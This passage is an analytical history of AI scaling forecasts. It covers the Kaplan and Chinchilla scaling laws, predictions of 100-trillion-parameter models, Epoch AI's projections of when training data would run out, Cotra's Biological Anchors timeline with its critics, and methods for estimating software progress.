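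The important errors were largest for the smallest models. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the large models in the study and about 90% for the small ones. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of an entire training run at the lowest budgets, so small models needed extra text to get past it. Because these errors shrank as the models grew, they made the fitted line too steep, whereas an error of the same proportion at every scale would have moved the line up or down without changing its slope. Everyone who extended the line to larger budgets therefore got a model that was too big.

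Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's group had not counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a tiny model and almost none of a large one. When Pearce and Song removed those parameters from the DeepMind formula and restricted it to model sizes in Kaplan's range, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Both studies attribute part of the discrepancy to the omitted layers, but they weigh the causes differently.

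The corrected rule has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts behind it and found that the main results survived sizable changes, though systematic errors could change the slope of the trend. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit the details needed to check this.

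Kaplan and colleagues had warned against extending their trends too far. Under their rule, training data grew so slowly with compute that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the scaling laws must fail at or before that point. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, already within a factor of three of their compute estimate.

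### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the new rule against Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model it had already trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6*ND*, in FLOP) |
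|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On the 62 tasks that DeepMind used from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared, although that model had more than seven times as many parameters and used about 1.5 times as much compute.

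The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens and a different mix of sources. DeepMind also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But the result agrees with the predictions from the smaller experiments. The corrected loss formula implies that a well-proportioned model would have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Some later estimates include this saving in software progress.

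In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded the June 2023 forecast in March 2022. Someone who looked only at parameter counts would have expected Chinchilla to do worse than Gopher, because it was smaller.

### Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters

By then, several companies had publicly extrapolated the growth in parameter counts. NVIDIA's *GTC21 Jensen Huang keynote* (2021) showed a chart of model sizes from a 94-million-parameter model in 2018 to GPT-3, captioned "100 trillion parameters models by 2023". AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Live Blog* (2021) recorded that the company expected models with several trillion parameters within a year.

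Four months later the chip company Cerebras announced a system for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) reported that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said models had become 1,000 times larger in two years and spoke of "brain-scale" networks. Feldman also told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later contradicted this, but the figure spread for more than a year. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* traces it to the Wired article, and its author admits to having helped spread it with a piece headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". Both companies sold hardware for large models, so they had a reason to welcome the trend.

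Simple arithmetic would have shown the problem even under Kaplan's rule. A model of 100 trillion parameters is 571 times the size of GPT-3. If size grows as compute to the power 0.73, the larger model needs 571^(1 ÷ 0.73), or about 6,000 times, as much compute. That is 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Under the corrected rule, with 20 tokens per parameter, the same model needs about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP and two quadrillion tokens of text. The trend from 2018 to 2020 was steep because developers started with small models and small budgets, and NVIDIA's chart did not show how much compute or text would be needed to continue it.

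OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put it at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 1/55 of the rumoured size. Leading models then shrank, which surprised even people who had expected slower growth. Erdil estimated from prices and serving speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. On the old trend, models would have approached 10 trillion parameters by then.

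Erdil thought the corrected scaling rule was only part of the cause, alongside other pressures that don't appear in a chart of past model sizes. After ChatGPT's release, companies had to serve far more users than they had planned for, and small models are cheaper to run. This gave companies a reason to "overtrain", that is, to train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. They also used large models to teach small ones. As models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering, cheap and fast generation became more valuable.

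He did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Developers have disclosed too little to settle that forecast. But the analyst firm Omdia found that parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 (BizTechReports, *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up*, 2026). The exact rate depends on which models are included. Some designs, such as Google's 1.7-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer (2021), use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so a high parameter count does not necessarily mean that a model needs a lot of computation.

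Small models improved in the meantime. The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 70 billion parameters in 2022 (Chinchilla) and 3.8 billion in 2024, an 18-fold reduction. A popular statistic, reported by Scientific American, puts the reduction at 142-fold because it overlooks Chinchilla and starts from a model with 540 billion parameters. Altman had compared the race for parameters to the race for processor clock speed, which chipmakers once advertised and then stopped raising, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

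### When the text would run out

Scaling training data in proportion to model size meant that the supply of text could become a limit. DeepMind projected that a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and a ten-trillion-parameter model would need 216 trillion. Most large models at the time were trained on 300 billion.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text. One projection of demand extended the historical trend, in which the largest language datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other applied the Chinchilla rule, that data grows with the square root of compute, to forecasts of training compute. For supply, they estimated how much text people write online and how much of it resembles the books, papers, news and filtered web pages that developers preferred. They put this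 high-quality stock at about 9 trillion words, growing only 4% to 5% a year. Epoch, the group behind the study, gave median dates of early and mid-2024 for when it would run out under the two projections. Lower-quality text would last until the 2030s or 2040s.

The forecast for high-quality text was wrong. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate for the entire stock of high-quality text, and datasets could still grow. Villalobos and colleagues published a revised forecast that year.

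| | 2022 forecast, high-quality text | 2024 forecast, public human text |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stock | about 10 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens (100 to 1,000 trillion) |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 (90% interval) | 2026 to 2032 (80% interval) |

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, attributes the change mainly to two findings from 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated books and papers, which raised the estimated supply of good text fivefold. The second was that developers could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. The early forecast had treated "high quality" as a property of the text, when it partly depended on how well developers could filter.

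A stock thirty times larger postponed the date by only four years. That is about what one should expect, because such gains happen once while datasets keep growing, and a dataset that grows 2.5× a year grows thirtyfold in 3.7 years. By the same calculation, training on repeated text accounts for between nine and 21 months of the delay.

In the 2024 forecast, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use all the available text. Training compute has stayed close to the forecast's path. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 5× growth a year the largest runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ in the first half of 2028. Overtrained models would use up the text sooner. Training on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter moves the date to 2027, and a hundred times would have moved it to 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained tenfold.

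In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) would end in its existing form, because compute was growing and there was only one internet. Others went further and took reports of disappointing new models as evidence that the limit had already arrived. The largest disclosed dataset was a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock, so public text as a whole had not run out, although a single developer may not have had access to all of it. Weaker gains from a larger run would not be evidence of a shortage, because under the DeepMind formula a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the loss above the floor, even with unlimited text.

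### Ways around the limit

Developers could let models grow while the dataset stays at 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that this could add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute before progress levelled off. Paying people to write would be a poor alternative. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed platforms might extend the data supply by a year and a half, but using them would raise serious legal and privacy problems.

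Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, has no such limit. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose the variety of human writing, and the early studies that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed found diminishing or even negative returns. Mixing in human text reduced the damage. Results were much better in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data.

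Developers can also use checkable tasks to train models without human-written text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems in a practice environment and learns from whether it succeeded. Together with synthetic data, this weakens the link between training compute and demand for human text that the exhaustion forecasts rely on. Developers can now use compute to generate and check attempts, so training compute can grow without a matching increase in parameters or human text, and without bringing the exhaustion date closer.

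By 2025 developers were using this route heavily. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and focused on post-training, the stages after pretraining. Another analysis listed there found that reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, at least on some benchmarks. So capability could rise a good deal without a larger supply of human text. But these cases don't show that the data limit is gone, since a developer may prefer post-training because it currently works better.

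Moving half of a run's compute away from pretraining delays the exhaustion of human text by only about five months if total compute still grows 5× a year. Moving nine tenths delays it by 17 months. A longer delay requires the share of compute used on human text to keep falling, or methods that learn more from each token.

In January, Epoch AI (2026) described its 2025 report for Google DeepMind, which examined whether compute, power or data would stop scaling before 2030 and judged each obstacle likely surmountable. In the same document, it sought funding for a three-month study of the supply, composition and cost of training data, including synthetic data and reinforcement learning environments, to assess whether scarcity was likely to become a binding constraint. Too little is public about what the leading developers train on for outsiders to answer that question. It is also unclear how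 far the skills models learn from automatically checkable problems transfer to work that no program can grade, which they have learned mainly from human text.

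## 2020 to 2026: the Biological Anchors forecast and its errors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, combined trends that most earlier forecasters had projected separately. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, and then how soon falling prices, rising budgets and better software would let a developer train one. Her median date was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and judges its date to be some twenty years too late. He mainly blames Cotra's estimate of software progress, which she put at about 1.3× a year and Epoch AI later put at 3×. But her growth rate for training compute was too low by nearly as much. A 2025 rerun of a similar model also suggests that updating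 the growth rates moved the date less than changing the assumption about how much work AI could already do.

### From the brain to a date

Cotra defined a transformative model as one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as the central value and multiplied it by ten because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain.

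Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra calculated the amount as

training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters *P*. Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶ FLOP and *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. *H* is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so her central estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

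Three of her six "anchors" use the formula with short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor also uses it, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor is the computation all animals have performed since the first neurons.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
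|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

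The medians come from Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report. The weights come from Alexander's first review of the report, *Biological Anchors* (2022); Epoch AI's summary reverses the weights for the short and long horizons. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

These figures assume the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra made three more assumptions:

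- Software progress halves the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and around $100 billion in 2040. Spending eventually reaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year.

For example, suppose a model requires 10³⁵ FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the training run would have cost $10¹⁸, far more than the world's annual output. If better software halves the required FLOP every three years, the requirement falls about 800-fold by 2049. Computing becomes about 3,100 times cheaper over the same period, so the run then costs $400 billion. A developer could just afford that if it spent 1% of US GDP, which would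 be roughly $500 billion by then.

Cotra made this comparison for her whole range of requirements. She estimated a 10% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How software progress became 1.3× a year

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the draft, she also warned that her estimates were still in flux. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's measurement of the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They had found a 25-fold reduction up to 2018. In 2019, a classifier called EfficientNet brought it to 44-fold by making 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and using half the computation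 on each. From 2012 to 2019, the compute required halved every 16 months, a reduction of about 1.7× a year.

The factor of 44 depended on some incidental choices. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the training data, although it came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a factor of 30.

Cotra thought a 16-month halving time was too fast for a transformative model. Many researchers had worked directly on image classification, which has a simple measure of success. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could only reduce the compute it would need indirectly, by improving methods on other tasks and hoping the gains carried over. They might also have to solve several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She also had a colleague's reading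 of Grace's 2013 study, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She settled on 2 to 3.5 years, an improvement of 1.2× to 1.4× a year, and said that some readers would reasonably adjust the 16-month figure down instead of up.

Hernandez and Brown believed that their method underestimated progress. They could start measuring only once a system had reached a given level of performance, so they missed the earlier reductions in compute that had made that level feasible. They thought that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo. They also found faster progress on other tasks, such as machine translation, where the compute required fell 61-fold in three years, or about 4× a year. They had few measurements and were unsure how far any of these rates applied to AI in general.

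Translation would have been a better guide than image classification because, of these tasks, it was the most similar to the work of the large language models that have since driven AI progress. Alexander explains Cotra's error similarly, saying that measured software progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and a hard one. Epoch AI's estimate of 3× is also uncertain, but even Hernandez and Brown's lowest rate was faster than the one Cotra used.

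### What each correction is worth

Alexander's 2026 review compares the growth rates in Cotra's model and in a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with the rates Epoch AI later measured. Davidson's model also includes AI's contribution to AI research.

| Growth per year | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.8× | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Software | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.4× | 2.5× | 10.7× |

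Cotra's 1.8× is the product of 1.4× for spending and 1.3× for FLOP per dollar. Davidson's 1.9× follows from his settings for spending, since hardware improves very slowly in his model. Neither model allows for longer training runs.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6× better every year, but this is probably a slip. Cotra's factors multiply to about 2.4×, and John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, gives 2.5× for the original. In Epoch AI's figures, 3.6× is the growth of training compute alone. The higher figure makes the original forecasts look less pessimistic than they were. Alexander puts the gap in Cotra's model at twelve orders of magnitude, which effective compute growing 3.6× a year would close by 2042.

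At a constant growth rate, the wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.4× | 32 | 2052 |
| Software at Hernandez and Brown's 1.7× | 3.1× | 24 | 2044 |
| Training compute at 3.6×, Cotra's software rate | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Software at 3×, Cotra's other rates | 5.5× | 16 | 2036 |
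| All of Epoch AI's rates | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The first row nearly matches Cotra's median, so the simple formula approximates her model reasonably well. Changing only software progress to 3× halves the wait. About half of that change comes from removing her adjustment to Hernandez and Brown's figure, and the rest from replacing their figure with a higher one.

Alexander writes that correcting the software rate alone would have brought the forecast very close. The table supports this, but correcting training compute alone would have brought it nearly as close. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 55% of the growth that Cotra missed and training compute for 45%. Alexander thinks she was close on spending and hardware prices, and notes that she left out run length. But longer runs would explain only about half of the shortfall in training compute, even if they lengthened by 1.4×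 a year, the higher of the rates Epoch AI has reported for language models.

A constant growth rate leaves out part of Cotra's forecast. She expected spending to rise very fast until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her $1 billion forecast for 2025 was, if anything, too high, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Her rate of 1.4× a year was for the years after this boom, so growth during the boom cannot fully test it. She also limited how far software could progress, so a higher software rate would matter less in her spreadsheet than in this calculation.

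The 2032 date also depends on both trends lasting. Software improvements would have to cut the required compute about 370,000-fold between 2020 and 2032. If hardware improves 1.4× a year and GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, the final run would cost about $280 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Anyone who accepts the 2032 date is therefore also predicting that a developer will spend roughly as much as Cotra's ceiling allows, two decades before her median forecast.

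### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Davidson's model, like Cotra's, starts with the effective compute required for AI that can perform every task in the economy, which it sets at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson assumed that this AI would need about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that could do 1% of the tasks, weighted by economic value. In the model, as AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks, it contributes more to research and speeds up its own development.

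Crox replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's, which he took as 4× to 5× a year for training compute and 3× for software, or about 12× in total. He also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and estimated that these systems had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. With that starting point, full automation on Davidson's scale would require 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than in the original model.

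| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New level of existing automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The new growth rates account for between three and five of the roughly eleven years, depending on which change is applied first. About half of the increase in growth came from software, so faster software progress explains a minority of the shift in this model. With Epoch AI's numbers alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034. Alexander writes that Crox's recalculation with those numbers gives 2030, but that date also depends on Crox's assumption about existing automation.

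That assumption has much less evidence behind it than the growth rates, and Crox acknowledged that it was hard to ground in data. He pointed to tests by the evaluation group METR, in which the best models of late 2024 matched human researchers given about four hours on a machine learning problem. The tests do not measure what share of a researcher's whole job such problems represent. Crox thought any value from 1% to 10% was defensible.

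In the rerun, software progress of 3× a year also requires research inputs to grow quickly. Cotra's model has software improve with time alone, whereas Davidson's makes progress depend on the researchers and compute that developers put into it. Each doubling of these inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. With the original 18% annual growth in inputs, software improves about 1.2× a year. To get 3×, Crox had to make the inputs grow 2.4× a year, which developers could not sustain on flat budgets.

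Crox did not expect either trend to continue unchanged, because training runs and the computers needed to serve customers would soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In a separate set of scenarios, he slowed the growth of training compute from about 4× a year to 2.5× in the early 2030s, and software progress from 3× to 2.25×. His overall estimate for full automation was about 2030, with 2026 as the aggressive case and 2035 as the conservative one.

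### The same inputs in a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks for 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required.

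| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for software to halve the compute required | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster software progress than Cotra did, which brought them closer to the later measurements, but their date was 40 years later than hers. Hadshar found that their different forecasts of spending growth contributed most to this gap. Many superforecasters had started from the cost of recent training runs, which some teams described as stable at about $10 million, and allowed for modest growth. Cotra had worked backwards from what large companies could afford and what a transformative model would be worth to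 them. By 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

The comparison is inexact because the tournament asked about software progress only for ImageNet and only until 2030, and because it asked about retail chip prices, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. Hadshar also tested slowing the superforecasters' estimate of software progress to a halving time of 2.7 years, the same proportional slowdown that Cotra had applied to Hernandez and Brown's estimate. This changed the results little.

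The superforecasters did not believe the model, which gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with their inputs. When asked directly, they gave 3.75%. That question defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy, as a year in which world GDP rises at least 15% above its previous peak. Cotra, by contrast, moved her own median to an earlier date, 2040, in August 2022, before the tournament ended.

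### The critics and Alexander's defence

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a huge computing requirement becomes affordable. Falling prices do matter in the model, since without them Cotra's other rates would take 46 years to close the gap instead of 32. But hardware prices have fallen about as fast as she expected since 2020, and they had little to do with her error. Alexander rejects the argument about Moore's law but credits nostalgebraist with the more useful observation that the software forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

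Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, revised the model in 2022 and obtained a median of 2036. He restored a software halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to Hernandez and Brown's figure, and assumed slightly slower hardware progress than Cotra had. He also expected a transformative model to need less computation per second than the brain, whereas Cotra had assumed it would need ten times as much as the brain. His date has held up much better than hers, though his rate of software progress was only about half of Epoch AI's.

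Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra used single numbers for the software and hardware rates, which made the model overconfident. If software improves at 1.2× a year, Cotra's lowest rate, the twelve orders of magnitude take 35 years. At the 4× a year that Hernandez and Brown found for translation, the same gain takes 14 years. The evidence she cited was therefore consistent with dates from 2034 to 2055, even without uncertainty about the brain. A range of software rates would have given much more weight to early dates than the 10% chance she put on 2031.

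Readers could change the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet, but this did not necessarily expose the problem. In his 2022 review, Alexander set the software halving time to 1.5 years, but he also slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth and reweighted the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. Several of them pushed the date later while faster software pulled it earlier, so the result did not isolate the effect of software.

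Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected to the anchors in a December 2021 essay. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he wrote, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect AI to use as much computation as a brain. Alexander replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchors barely changes the date. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had pointed out that her estimate of the computation required spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. At her growth rates, each order of magnitude shifts the date by 2.7 years, so the lifetime and evolution anchors are 35 years apart. At Epoch AI's rates, they are less than 13 years apart.

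Fast growth means that errors in the anchors shift the forecast date less, but it does not make the anchors right. A critic replying to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argued that averaging several estimates helps only if the method behind them is sound. The evolution anchor, for instance, treats the average animal as a nematode worm, and the critic doubted that computation in worms has any bearing on how much computation a developer needs. An estimate is no more likely to be right because it falls between two poor ones. In Crox's rerun, lowering the compute requirement 5,000-fold moved the date by eight years, so the choice of requirement seems to matter more than Alexander suggests.

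Yudkowsky's other main argument was that AI would advance through new kinds of methods, which a steady rate of software progress cannot represent. He reasoned that if software progress halves the compute required every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much compute, which he thought plainly false.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, answered with an example from chess. Using a modern program, a player could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Modern hardware would have saved far more than a factor of 1,000. Christiano added that the comparison reverses at the playing strength of 2015, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far. His example supports Yudkowsky's test as much as it answers it, because software progress can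 reduce the computation needed for old achievements at a modest rate, and that rate may still be a poor guide to new ones.

Cotra's critics and defenders now agree with Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would probably arrive earlier than she expected, but they disagree about whether his reasoning was right. Alexander argues that no new paradigm has appeared and that progress has come from scaling, much as Cotra assumed. He treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a kink in the trend that was too small to explain her error. The LessWrong reply describes it as exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. According to the reply, capabilities advanced quickly even though GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, compared with increases of about 100 times between earlier generations.

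Alexander has the better argument about Cotra's inputs. Epoch AI's estimate of 3× a year is based on language models that predate reasoning models, so her rate of software progress was already too low without them. But reasoning models do weaken the link between training compute and capability, and her whole method depends on that link. A commenter on LessWrong defended Cotra on this point too, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and so cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

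Another commenter doubted that a better estimate of software progress would have changed the published forecast. The commenter thought that if the inputs had produced a date in the 2030s, Cotra might have adjusted other inputs until the date seemed reasonable, without intending to mislead anyone. Alexander answered that she had little choice about the software rate, because Hernandez and Brown's was practically the only relevant study then. The commenter replied that when Cotra moved her median to 2040, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of software progress. Cotra had attributed those changes mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events. With that many adjustable inputs, a forecaster in 2020 could have defended a date in the 2040s using the same evidence about software.

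## 2024 to 2026: what estimates of software progress measure

Cotra's rate of software progress was too low, but researchers don't agree on the right one. Central estimates since 2024 range from 3× to 20× a year, with intervals from 1.5× to 400×. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. The compute needed for a given result can fall because someone invents a better method, because developers use an older method at a larger scale, because training data improves, or because a small model learns from a large one. If training compute stopped growing, only some of these gains would continue.

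### Following a fixed score

The simpler way to estimate software progress is to choose a fixed level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plot their compute against their release dates. If the first model needed 10²⁵ FLOP and one released two years later needed 10²⁴, software progress was √10, or about 3.2×, a year. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the level.

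The method needs few assumptions, but each line usually rests on a handful of models, and one odd model can ruin it. In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, researcher Anson Ho mentions a line that implied progress of 30,000× a year. In another case, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that pace would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million. More probably, xAI had used more compute than the result required.

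The estimated rate of progress also depends on the score chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60% accuracy had halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy had halved every 0.67 months. At these rates, the compute needed falls by factors of 2.9 and about 250,000 per year, respectively.

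### Fitting an equation

Other researchers fit one equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues took the loss formula from the Chinchilla paper and multiplied the number of parameters *N* and the amount of data *D* by quality factors *p* and *q*:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ (*pN*)^α + *B* ÷ (*qD*)^β

Both factors grow at a constant yearly rate. If *q* doubles, half as much data achieves the same loss, so the growth of the two factors gives the rate of software progress. This approach uses every model in the dataset instead of only the record-holders, but it works only if the equation is right. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date, which is false. It also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is doubtful.

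*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and other researchers, placed models tested on different benchmarks on a single capability scale and applied both methods to that scale. Aaron Scher tracked fixed scores among recent models, and Whitfill and colleagues used a statistical model of time horizons.

| Estimate | Method | Software progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
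| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | fixed score | 16× (median); 20× (overall guess) | 2× to 200× (80%, for the guess) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | equation | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| The same paper, simple regression | equation | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same paper, direct comparison of models | fixed score | 10× | 2× to 400× (full range) |
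| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | equation | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Epoch AI newsletter, 2026 | judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Over five years, progress of 3× a year compounds to a 243-fold gain, and 10× a year to a 100,000-fold gain. The first interval in the table is wider than the one Ho and colleagues published because it was recalculated with newer data. The figures for Whitfill and colleagues come from the newsletter and differ slightly from the 3.5× (2× to 37×) given at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study, but that range is narrower than the evidence supports.

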